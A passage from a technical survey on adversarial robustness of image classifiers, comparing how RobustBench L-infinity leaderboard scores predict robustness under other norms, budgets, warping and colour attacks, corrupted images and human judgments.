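Each network went through 86 tests, about 60,700 in all. One used the original test images and the attack the network was trained against. Another 79 used the same attack on different images. For a CIFAR-10 network, these were 75 corrupted test sets (15 corruptions at five strengths each) and four sets of photographs from other sources. The 23 dataset shifts in the study's abstract are the 15 corruptions, these four sets of photographs, and four more for ImageNet. The last six tests, called threat shifts, used the original images but changed the attack. For L-infinity networks, these were an L-infinity attack at 12/255, an L2 attack at 0.5, and four attacks that are not bounded by a norm.

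AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many tests, so the team used MM5, an attack that runs about 32 times faster. On RobustBench's public networks, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Two networks looked slightly too robust under MM5, so the team retested them with a stronger version. The team compared the attacks in the norm each network was trained for, so the comparison is weaker evidence of MM5's strength when it attacks an L-infinity network in L2.

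### Results at 12/255 and in L2

For a CIFAR-10 network with a leaderboard score of $x$, the 2023 preprint of the study gives these two lines:

$$\hat{y}_{12/255} = 0.96\,x - 17.26 \quad (R^2 = 0.98), \qquad \hat{y}_{L2} = 0.36\,x + 43.48 \quad (R^2 = 0.74).$$

The conference version reports the same effective robustness for the same networks to two decimal places, so the fitted line for the average of the six attacks, with a slope of about 0.47, seems not to have changed between versions.

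According to the first line, the leaderboard's rise from 49.25% to 73.71% should have raised robust accuracy at 12/255 from 30.0% to 53.5%, a gain almost as large. The two scores are closely related by construction, since the 12/255 budget includes every change allowed at 8/255. But networks could still have learned to resist changes of up to 8/255 and no more, as the MNIST networks with learned thresholds nearly did. The high slope shows that CIFAR-10 networks in general have not done this.

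The same rise in L-infinity robustness corresponds to an 8.8-point gain in L2 robustness, from 61.2% to 70.0%. Part of that gain comes from better recognition, because clean accuracy rose by 6.7 points over the same period. If the predictions hold, the share of correctly classified images that also withstand the L2 attack rose only from 70% to 75%. Retraining gives a larger gain of about 0.73 L2 points for each L-infinity point, twice the rate for a network that isn't retrained.

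The relationship must stop being linear somewhere below the range of the fit. The intercept of 43.48 implies that a network with no L-infinity robustness would still withstand the L2 attack on 43% of images, but the undefended network in RobustBench's tables scores zero in both norms. Adversarial training for L-infinity brings a large amount of L2 robustness as soon as it works at all, and later improvements add to it slowly.

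Networks trained for L2 robustness gain 0.87 points of robust accuracy in L-infinity at 8/255 for each point they gain in L2, with an R-squared of 0.84. This slope is steeper than the one for networks trained for L-infinity and tested in L2, but the resulting accuracy is lower. A network with 80% robust accuracy in L2 should have only about 38% in L-infinity.

### The L2 correlation among stronger networks

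The study describes the correlation between norms as strong, with an R-squared of 0.74, but its appendix gives reason to doubt that the correlation holds among the best networks. The appendix repeats the fit with successively higher minimums for the sum of clean and robust accuracy, and once with only the public networks.

| Networks in the fit | R-squared, L-infinity at 12/255 | R-squared, L2 at 0.5 |
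|---|---|---|
| Sum of at least 110 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| At least 120 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| At least 130 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| At least 140 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Public networks only | 0.91 | 0.46 |

A minimum sum of 140 is moderate. It excludes TRADES, a 2019 method whose network has a sum of 137.5 in this study, and keeps the part of the ranking where progress has been made since. Among the networks that meet this minimum, the leaderboard score accounts for about two fifths of the variation in L2 robustness.

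Statisticians call one likely reason restricted range. If β is the slope, $s_x$ the spread of the leaderboard scores and σ the typical distance of a network from the line, then

$$R^2 = \frac{\beta^2 s_x^2}{\beta^2 s_x^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Removing weak networks reduces the spread $s_x$. If the slope and scatter stay the same, shrinking $s_x$ to slightly less than half its original value lowers R-squared from 0.74 to 0.38. The drop in the table therefore doesn't prove that the relationship changes near the top, but it does mean that differences between leading networks are small compared with the scatter, which is what matters when choosing among them.

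The same effect inflates the correlation in the full pool, where hundreds of home-trained networks extend the range downwards. These networks also resemble one another. Fifteen versions of one design, trained with a few closely related methods, are likely to lie near a common line, so they are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence. The public networks may resemble one another less, which could explain why their R-squared is only 0.46. Their leaderboard scores range from 43% to 71%, so restricted range can hardly be the main explanation.

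Removing weak networks does not always lower R-squared. Among the L2 networks, the R-squared for L-infinity at 8/255 rises from 0.84 to 0.98 as the minimum goes up to 140, because the weak networks were the ones far from the fitted line.

### The same networks in three norms

*Adversarial Frontiers* provides an independent check by publishing scores for 20 CIFAR-10 networks in several norms, each measured on 1,000 test images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for eleven networks trained for L-infinity, followed by four trained for other norms. Each network is listed under the first author of its source paper or software.

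| Network | Trained for | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | L-infinity | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| Cui | L-infinity | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| Gowal, larger score | L-infinity | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Xu | L-infinity | 64.8% | 69.2% | 9.5% |
| Pang | L-infinity | 62.5% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Rebuffi | L-infinity | 61.9% | 67.3% | 14.7% |
| Gowal, smaller score | L-infinity | 58.6% | 65.8% | 11.1% |
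| Chen | L-infinity | 57.9% | 64.9% | 10.7% |
| Rade | L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| Addepalli | L-infinity | 51.1% | 58.4% | 16.5% |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 51.0% | 59.3% | 4.7% |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Engstrom | L2 | 29.6% | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| Jiang | L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

For L2, a line fitted to the eleven L-infinity networks has a slope of 0.59 and an R-squared of 0.75. Leaving out the two weakest networks, Addepalli's and Engstrom's, lowers the slope to 0.41 and R-squared to 0.40. The typical distance from the line is 2.2 points in both fits. The biggest change is in the range of leaderboard scores, which shrinks from 17 points to 10. Some of the scatter must be sampling noise, since a score measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Eleven networks are also a small collection,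 but the pattern is the same as in the larger study.

Adding a weak network has the opposite effect. *Adversarial Frontiers* includes a twelfth L-infinity network, by Stutz and colleagues, which the table omits because it scores 0.0% in all three norms. Its developers meant it to reject images on which its confidence is low, but these tests don't allow rejection. Including this network in the fit raises R-squared for L2 from 0.75 to 0.97.

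L1 scores show no correlation with L-infinity scores across the eleven networks (slope 0.02, R-squared 0.001). Addepalli's network, second from the bottom in L-infinity, has the highest L1 score. The lack of correlation agrees with the geometric argument that L-infinity training does little against L1 attacks. Adding Stutz's network would raise R-squared to 0.40, which a reader could mistake for moderate carry-over to L1.

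In the L2 column, Wang's 2023 L-infinity network withstands the attack on 71.1% of images. Engstrom's L2 network, trained in 2019 with plain adversarial training, withstands it on 70.3%. Four years of progress on L-infinity robustness thus brought L-infinity networks to about the same L2 robustness that training for L2 already gave in 2019.

*Adversarial Frontiers* also ran its own combination of attacks, which lowered the L2 score of every L-infinity network in the table by between 0.1 and 1.5 points but did not lower the score of any L2 network. AutoAttack therefore seems to overstate carry-over to L2 slightly, though not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

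### The worst of many attacks

An attacker who can choose the norm will choose the one in which the network is weakest. For all eleven L-infinity networks that norm is L1, where they score between 4.7% and 16.5%. Wang's L-infinity network scores 16.8 points higher than Engstrom's on the leaderboard test, but only 6.6 points higher under L1 (11.3% against 4.7%). Rade's L2 network, a small ResNet-18 not trained against L1 attacks, has the highest minimum over the three norms in the table, at 43.1%. An attacker who tries all three norms on every image would reduce robust accuracy further, because different attacks succeed on different images.

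MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, extends this approach to 16 defended networks and 180 attacks, including shape distortions and colour changes as well as attacks bounded by several norms. They found that defences had improved in average robustness over these attacks. Against the worst attack, however, every network's accuracy was below 10%, the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10.

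That worst-case result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks are, because it takes the minimum over twenty strengths of each type of attack, and a large enough budget defeats any classifier. This objection applies less to the three-norm comparison, which uses only the usual budgets, and its worst case is also far below the leaderboard score.

### Ranking networks over all budgets

A leaderboard that uses one budget can also mislead within a single norm. Suppose network A withstands 70% of attacks at the leaderboard's budget and network B withstands 65%, but A's robustness falls below B's at slightly larger budgets. B is then the better choice against a slightly stronger attacker. *Adversarial Frontiers* plots robust accuracy at every budget to detect such cases.

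Doing this with AutoAttack would require a separate run for each budget, so the study uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. If the smallest change found for an image has size 0.7, the image counts as robust at every budget below 0.7 and as broken at 0.7 and above. One search per image therefore yields the whole curve. No single attack finds the smallest change for every image, so the study combines several. A selection procedure divides a fixed amount of computation among them, at each step giving more to the attack that lowers the curves most per unit of added computation.

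The study then ranks the networks with what it calls the Defense Optimality Index. The index is the area under a network's curve, divided by the area under the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network in the collection. The area under such a curve equals the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. If $d_i(f)$ is the smallest change found for image $i$ and network $f$, with $d_i(f) = 0$ for an image that the network gets wrong without an attack, the index is

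$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_g d_i(g)},$$

where $g$ runs over all networks in the collection.

In L2, the ranking depends heavily on the budget. When the study ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of this movement occurs at the ends of the range, because the order at tiny budgets is nearly that of clean accuracy and most scores at very large budgets are close to zero. But some networks that are far apart at the standard budget also swap places. Wang's L-infinity network leads Maini's, which was trained for three norms at once, by 12.2 points at an L2 budget of 0.5. Maini's network overtakes it at larger budgets and scores slightly higher on the index over the whole range, at 60.4% to 59.5%.

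L-infinity rankings appear steadier. The study shows only one pair of networks, both ImageNet networks, changing places beyond the leaderboard's L-infinity budget. The study's index implies that at least one more pair changes places in the CIFAR-10 collection. Gowal's higher-scoring network is about a point behind Wang's and Cui's at 8/255, yet it ranks first in L-infinity over all budgets, with 87.7% to their 83.7% and 83.8%. Because its curve encloses a larger area than either of theirs, it must lie above each of them at some budget.

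The same Gowal network ranks 16th of 20 in L2, 14th in L1 and 13th in L0. Over the whole range of L2 budgets, all four networks trained for L2 rank above every network trained only for L-infinity. One of the four, Engstrom's from 2019, was only level with the best L-infinity networks at a budget of 0.5. The L-infinity networks also have similar scores on the L2 index, between 54.2% and 60.5% except for Engstrom's L-infinity network at 48.5%. These scores are almost unrelated to the networks' leaderboard scores (the R-squared for these ten networks is 0.05). Much of the apparent L2 progress at a budget of 0.5 therefore does not extend to much larger budgets.

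Under L1, the best L-infinity network scores 31.6% on the index, below the worst L2 network's 46.4%. Leaderboard gains seem to carry over slightly better to L0, where Engstrom's L-infinity network scores 24.7% and Wang's scores 36.3%. But Addepalli's network, which has nearly the same leaderboard score as Engstrom's, scores 37.8% under L0, and a network that Zhong and colleagues trained for L0 scores 72.2%.

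Ranking over all budgets avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, but the average distance it uses gives most weight to the images that are hardest to attack. These images contribute at budgets well beyond the leaderboard's. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class even at 8/255, so a high index may partly reflect resistance to changes that should alter the answer. The index also depends on which networks are in the collection, as the ranking study acknowledges, because a new defence can raise the standard for all the others.

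### Changing the training budget

Every L-infinity network for CIFAR-10 in *OODRobustBench* was trained for the same budget, 8/255. Comparisons between networks trained for different budgets give a very different result. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different L-infinity budget, and tested each network at all five budgets. They used 20-step projected gradient descent, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

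| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Conditional network | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

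In nearly every column, the best of the five networks is the one trained for that budget. The four adversarially trained networks rank in exactly opposite orders at 1/255 and 8/255, so the one that best resists the smallest attacks would come last of the four on a leaderboard at 8/255.

The table's last row shows Hou and Liu's own proposal, a single network that receives the expected budget as an extra input. A small added component uses that number to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and it increases the parameter count by 4.6%. During training the budget varies at random. When the input budget matches the attack's, this network does better than all five specialists at every budget above zero. The results on larger and harder datasets are less consistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, the conditional version of a WideResNet-28-10 has 21.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6%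 for the specialist.

The conditional network's results suggest that much of the conflict between budgets comes from using one set of features for all of them. The network doesn't solve the problem for a user who doesn't know how strong the attack will be, because someone still has to choose the setting. Hou and Liu also trained a plain ResNet-18 on randomly varying budgets without giving it the budget as an input. It had 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, both lower than the network trained only at 8/255, but its average over all five tests was better.

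### Prediction and cause

A correlation across a collection of models is weak evidence about the effect of a change in training. In *OODRobustBench*, models that score higher at 8/255 also score higher at 12/255, with an R-squared of 0.98, but the models in that collection share the same training budget. In results like Hou and Liu's, where only the training budget varies, a higher score at 8/255 goes with a lower score at 1/255.

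The training norm is a similar case. Rade's two networks in the three-norm table share a design, but one is trained for L-infinity and the other for L2. The L2 network scores 13.5 points lower in L-infinity, 11.4 points higher in L2 and 37.8 points higher in L1. A line fitted to L-infinity networks alone would have predicted a lower L2 score. That line is a valid description of the networks it was fitted to, but a developer can't use it to predict the effect of a change that those networks don't contain.

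A fitted line can predict the score of another network from the same mixture of methods, but not precisely enough to rank networks with similar scores. In the fit to the nine strongest networks from *Adversarial Frontiers*, a three-point lead on the leaderboard test predicts a 1.2-point lead in L2, while a typical network lies 2.2 points from the line. A developer choosing between two networks three points apart would learn more by running the L2 attack on both. In a collection with the broad range of *OODRobustBench*, a 20-point lead on the leaderboard is a fair guide to which network is more robust in L2, but not in L1.

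## Collections of robust models tested with attacks not bounded by a norm

An attacker can change colour values by large amounts without changing much of what a person sees. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes hardly any visible difference, but some colour values may jump by 200 of the 255 steps where a white truck meets a dark road. Robustness at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to such a change. Researchers have therefore tested robust networks with attacks that warp, recolour or otherwise alter a picture without limiting the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm of the change. Networks higher on the leaderboard resist recolouring much better, but they have gained little against warps or against changes limited by a learned measure of similarity.

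### Warps, colour changes and perceptual distance

Four of the six threat shifts in *OODRobustBench* are attacks of this kind, with budgets that Li and colleagues took from earlier work.

StAdv warps an image by shifting each pixel slightly, and searches for the shifts that most mislead the network. Neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same way, so the result looks slightly bent.

ReColor applies a single colour-changing rule to the whole picture, so if it turns one shade of green slightly yellower, it does so wherever that shade occurs. The budget of 0.06 limits how far any colour may move on a scale from 0 to 1.

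PPGD and LPA limit changes to an image using a perceptual distance called LPIPS. LPIPS feeds two images into a neural network and measures how much the network's internal features differ, which matches people's judgments of similarity better than comparing colour values does. Both attacks may make any change that keeps this distance below 0.5. PPGD is projected gradient descent with this limit. LPA instead subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit from the quantity it maximises, so it can exceed the limit during the search. Because both attacks have the same limit, any difference between a network's two scores comes from how well each attack searches.

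### How well the leaderboard score predicts each one

The table shows the fits for CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. Rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The predicted scores are the values of the fitted lines at 49.25% and 73.71%, the leaderboard's starting and current top scores.

| Attack | R-squared | Rank correlation | Slope | Predicted at 49.25% | Predicted at 73.71% | R-squared, public networks only |
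|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 62% | 88% | 0.49 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 7.0% | 12.1% | 0.00 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 5.7% | 8.9% | 0.02 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.026 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

A one-point gain on the leaderboard corresponds to a gain of about one point against recolouring attacks, but the full 24-point rise on the leaderboard corresponds to a gain of about 3 points against warping attacks. If the linear trends continued, a network with a perfect leaderboard score would withstand only 18% of PPGD attacks, 12% of StAdv attacks and 2% of LPA attacks.

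The rank correlations are higher than the R-squared values suggest. A few networks far above the line can greatly worsen a straight-line fit without changing the order of the others much, so the leaderboard score still partly predicts which networks resist warps better. But this seems to be mostly due to the weaker networks that Li and colleagues trained themselves. Among the public networks, the leaderboard score explains at most 2% of the variation under StAdv, PPGD or LPA.

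Averaging scores under the four attacks gives a much more favourable result, with an R-squared of 0.62, but it hides the split between attacks because ReColor dominates the average. Scores under ReColor vary about three times as much across networks as scores under PPGD or StAdv. The slope for the average is the mean of the four slopes, 0.37, and ReColor contributes three quarters of it. Averaging also hides differences between attacks on a single network. Wang's WideResNet-70-16 averages 35.8% over all six threat shifts, but no single shift is predicted to give a score close to that. For its leaderboard score, the fitted lines predict about 85% under ReColor, 69% in L2, 51% at 12/255, 12% under PPGD, 9% under StAdv and 1% under LPA.

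ReColor probably differs because recolouring resembles the attack these networks were trained against. A budget of 0.06 is about 15/255, not much more than the 12/255 at which leaderboard gains carry over almost fully. This comparison is rough, since the colour scale may not use the red, green and blue values that the L-infinity norm measures. The attacker also has far less freedom than in an L-infinity attack, because all pixels of one colour must change in the same way. That would explain why the networks score higher under ReColor than on the leaderboard test. StAdv does not limit how much a colour value changes, and LPIPS limits it only indirectly.

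### L2 networks and ImageNet networks

The pattern differs for networks trained for L2 robustness at 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet networks trained for L-infinity robustness at 4/255. Each cell gives R-squared, with the slope in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColor | 0.83 (1.1) | 0.52 (1.0) | 0.95 (0.98) |
| PPGD | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.30) | 0.64 (0.47) |
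| StAdv | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.33 (0.064) | 0.52 (0.074) |
| LPA | 0.02 (0.026) | 0.40 (0.059) | 0.01 (−0.001) |

The score in the training norm predicts results under PPGD, StAdv and LPA better for L2 networks than for L-infinity networks. Including only public L2 networks improves the fit to 0.79, 0.64 and 0.61. Li and colleagues explain that home-trained and public L2 networks follow different lines, so mixing them weakens the fit.

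Better prediction does not mean high robustness. The lines fitted to the full pool predict that the L2 leader scores about 3% under StAdv, 2% under LPA and 56% under ReColor, where the L-infinity leader's predicted score is 88%. But lines fitted to a mixed pool may fit the best networks poorly. Between Engstrom's L2 network of 2019 and Wang's of 2023, the L2 score rose by 15.7 points and the average over six other attacks rose by 18.9, from 17.7% to 36.7%. Two of those six attacks are bounded by norms, and published scores don't show how much of the rise came from the other four. The rise only brought Wang's L2 network level with his L-infinity network.

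On ImageNet, the leaderboard score predicts accuracy well under PPGD attacks and fairly well under StAdv attacks. However, a network that scores ten points higher on the leaderboard test should score less than one point higher under StAdv.

### Training against one type of change and testing on another

A collection of L-infinity networks can't show whether training for another type of change would do better. Finding out requires training networks against each type and attacking every network with all of them, which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) did in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used five types of attack: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic deformation (a smooth warp, similar to StAdv) and a JPEG attack. The JPEG attack converts the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG files store, and changes each coefficient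 by at most the budget. Each type had six or seven budgets, each twice the previous one, for a total of 32 attacks.

The networks were all ResNet-50s. During training, the attack tried to make the network assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class, using a random budget up to a maximum. The tests used more attack steps than the training, for example 50 instead of 10 for norm-bounded attacks.

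Training against strong elastic deformation improved accuracy under that attack and reduced it under all four other types. This negative conversion rate appeared over a wide range of budgets. L2 training was the best general choice. L2 networks were slightly less accurate than matching L-infinity networks under L-infinity attacks and more accurate under every other type, at every budget where L-infinity training helped at all.

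Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of budgets can easily mislead. When they deliberately kept only part of each budget range, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they do in the full results. For every attack, they recommend a range that starts where training against the attack reduces accuracy by almost nothing, and ends where the attack either substantially reduces even a specially trained network's accuracy or begins to confuse people.

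### ImageNet-UA

The same group then built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, around that recommendation. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added attacks that place fog, snow or a striped noise pattern over the picture. This fog is adversarial, unlike the fog in CIFAR-10-C, because the attacker adjusts its shape to mislead the network. The benchmark consists of these three attacks plus L1, elastic and JPEG, each at six budgets. Max Kaufmann and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023. Li and colleagues left its attacks out of *OODRobustBench* to save computation.

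For a network $M$ and an attack $A$ with budgets $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy that a fixed network design reaches at that budget after adversarial training against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network is as robust to the attack as networks trained against it. The team tested 48 adversarially trained networks, some of which are in the table. The last column gives the mean score over the six benchmark attacks.

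| Trained against | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Mean over six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, 1200/255 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

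L-infinity training with a budget of up to 4/255, which RobustBench also uses for its ImageNet ranking, improves robustness to other attacks too. At 4/255, the mean score over those attacks is triple that of ordinary training. With larger budgets, the L-infinity score rises by another 17 points, but the mean over the other attacks falls by almost 5. Lower clean accuracy may explain some of this fall, but the last network in the table has lost nearly as much clean accuracy and has the highest mean. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks' robustness becomes less general as they fit L-infinity attacks.

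The network trained at 4/255 in L-infinity and the one trained at 1200/255 in L2 have almost the same L-infinity score and similar clean accuracy, but the L2 network's mean is 4.5 points higher. A ranking by L-infinity score would place them about level. Including L1 among the six attacks probably favours the L2 network.

These results show that a higher L-infinity score can come with lower robustness to other attacks. They don't show that ordinary leaderboard progress has this effect, because they come from changing the training budget or norm, while developers on the leaderboard keep both fixed and improve the data, the network or the training loss.

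### An attack on the frequencies

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, limit how much an attack can change an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and the attack may change the strength of every wave by up to the budget. This limit is also an L-infinity norm, but it applies to the waves instead of the colour values. The choice comes from a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, ordinary training makes linear convolutional networks robust to exactly this type of change. The attacker can also change only the low or only the high frequencies.

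Faghri and colleagues ran the attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. At a budget of 20/255, the top defences had almost no accuracy. Networks trained to resist common corruptions withstood the attack about as well as those trained to resist L2 or L-infinity attacks.

The drop to almost zero is less bad than it sounds, because few networks could be expected to stay accurate against changes this large. With the scaling in the theoretical part of the paper, the transform preserves the L2 length of a change, so an attacker who uses the full budget on every wave makes a change of length 20/255 × 55.4 = 4.35. That is two and a half times the longest change the leaderboard's threat model allows. The comparison with corruption-trained networks is more informative, but only at budgets small enough that some networks still classify a fair share of the images correctly.

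### Hand-picked budgets and scores near zero

The same reply applies to the other attacks in this section. A researcher picked each budget by hand, and some of the changes are visible. Li and colleagues themselves class StAdv and ReColor as perceptible. If an attack is so strong that every network scores close to zero, the scores can't correlate with the leaderboard, whatever the networks have learned.

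For LPA this objection is largely right. On ImageNet, the fitted line predicts an accuracy below 0.1% for every network in the collection, so the R-squared of 0.01 is not evidence about whether gains carry over at a smaller perceptual budget. On CIFAR-10 the predicted scores are around 1%, and the rank correlation of 0.55 suggests that a weaker version of LPA might rank the networks in roughly the leaderboard's order. PPGD gives higher scores than LPA at the same budget, but only because it misses adversarial examples that LPA finds. A better test would use LPA with a smaller budget.

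The objection applies less to StAdv. An accuracy of 5% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard error of only 0.2 points, so small differences between networks are measurable. The ImageNet networks have even lower predicted scores under StAdv, at most about 3%, yet the leaderboard score accounts for half of the variation among them, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks therefore differ in their resistance to warps for reasons the leaderboard doesn't capture. The budgets also aren't impossible to withstand, since a few unusual training methods produce networks whose average over the six attacks is 9 to 16 points above the fitted line.

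Low scores make the slopes hard to interpret. A slope of 0.13 under StAdv at one budget doesn't rule out a much higher slope under milder warps, where the models still classify more images correctly. Finding out requires testing over a range of budgets, as ImageNet-UA does. Its mean scores for adversarially trained networks run from about 27 to 51 out of 100, well above zero, and they still don't follow the L-infinity score.

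A person who sees a visibly bent or foggy picture of a dog still calls it a dog, so a network that calls it something else has made a mistake. Visible changes are a problem only if they change the image's class, and Bartoldson and colleagues found in their labelling test that attacks within the leaderboard's own budget sometimes change the class too. The arbitrary choice of attacks is a stronger objection to averages. Replacing StAdv with a second colour attack would raise the average correlation in *OODRobustBench* without any change in the networks, so the results for separate attacks are more useful than any combined figure.

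### Do robust networks categorise pictures as people do?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust networks without using a perturbation budget. They looked for pictures on which two networks confidently disagreed and asked people which network was right. If more robust networks learn categories closer to human ones, people should agree with them more often.

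The team started with four ImageNet networks trained for L-infinity robustness at 4/255: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, such as lion and race car, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one network classified the picture as the first class and the other classified it as the second. The search covered eight classes and produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and stating how sure they were, so each picture received ten judgments.

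People largely agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, which is chance level. The match stayed at chance even for pictures on which all ten viewers agreed.

The average over the four networks has to be about 50% whatever people choose, because the two targeted networks always disagree and each answer matches exactly one of them. One network could still have stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who shared one network's preferences, that network matched them about 86% of the time. No network stood out in the real data. The Swin-L did no better than the ResNet-101, although it is 20 points more robust. On pictures made to target other networks, where all four did better than chance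 (65% to 72%), the ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than the Swin-L did.

A second test used 17 other networks from RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, none of which was used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgments, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. Robust accuracy, clean accuracy and size did not significantly predict a network's agreement with people (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With 17 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship, though a strong one is unlikely.

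The pictures are far from ordinary photographs, outside the region where adversarial training constrains a network's output, and the search chose them because robust networks disagree about them. Agreement on typical images would certainly be higher. The networks also differ in design and training data, and nobody has run the experiment on the networks in the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Subject to these limits, Reznik and colleagues conclude that further L-infinity gains on RobustBench should not by themselves be expected to make networks categorize images more like people do.

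## Collections of robust models tested on corrupted and new images

Robust networks can also be tested on shifted images, such as photographs altered by fog or camera noise or drawn from a new dataset. Their accuracy on these images can be measured without an attack (clean accuracy) or under attack (robust accuracy). The leaderboard score predicts robust accuracy on shifted images about as well as it predicts robustness to a larger L-infinity budget. It predicts clean accuracy on them poorly, and that weak relationship exists because higher-ranked networks also tend to be more accurate on ordinary images.

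### RobustBench's own test and a wider pool

Croce and colleagues ran the first such comparison on RobustBench's own collection, which then held 39 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, 17 for L2 and 7 for common corruptions. They used the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C and the photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 newly collected images from the same source as CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 adds ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher clean accuracy on all three sets. When the team attacked these images with AutoAttack, robust accuracy on them also rose with the leaderboard score.

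Li and colleagues object that this pool of 39 networks is small for a claim about robust models in general, and narrow because all of them are variations of ResNet and WideResNet. Their 396 L-infinity networks for CIFAR-10, many of which they trained themselves, cover a much wider range of designs. The table gives R-squared for the four possible pairings, with scores on shifted data averaged over corruptions and new photographs.

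| Score on ordinary test images | Clean accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Robust accuracy (leaderboard score) | 0.18 | 0.99 |

Clean accuracy on shifted images follows clean accuracy on ordinary images almost perfectly, and the same is true of robust accuracy. Each measure on shifted images is only weakly related to the other measure on ordinary images. RobustBench's finding about robust accuracy therefore holds in the wider pool of models, but its finding about clean accuracy largely disappears.

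### Robust accuracy on shifted images

The next table breaks down the bottom right-hand figure. The predicted scores are again the values of the fitted lines at the leaderboard's first and current top scores, 49.25% and 73.71%.

| Test images | Slope | R-squared | Predicted at 49.25% | Predicted at 73.71% | R-squared, public networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 34% | 56% | 0.95 |
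| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 32% | 52% | 0.97 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 27% | 42% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR10-R | 0.25 | 0.93 | 8% | 14% | 0.88 |
| *All four new sources* | 0.64 | 0.99 | 25% | 41% | 0.97 |
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 46% | 70% | 0.93 |
| JPEG compression | 0.90 | 0.98 | 43% | 65% | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.86 | 38% | 55% | 0.35 |
| Impulse noise | 0.65 | 0.81 | 35% | 51% | 0.25 |
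| Fog | 0.49 | 0.97 | 17% | 29% | 0.85 |
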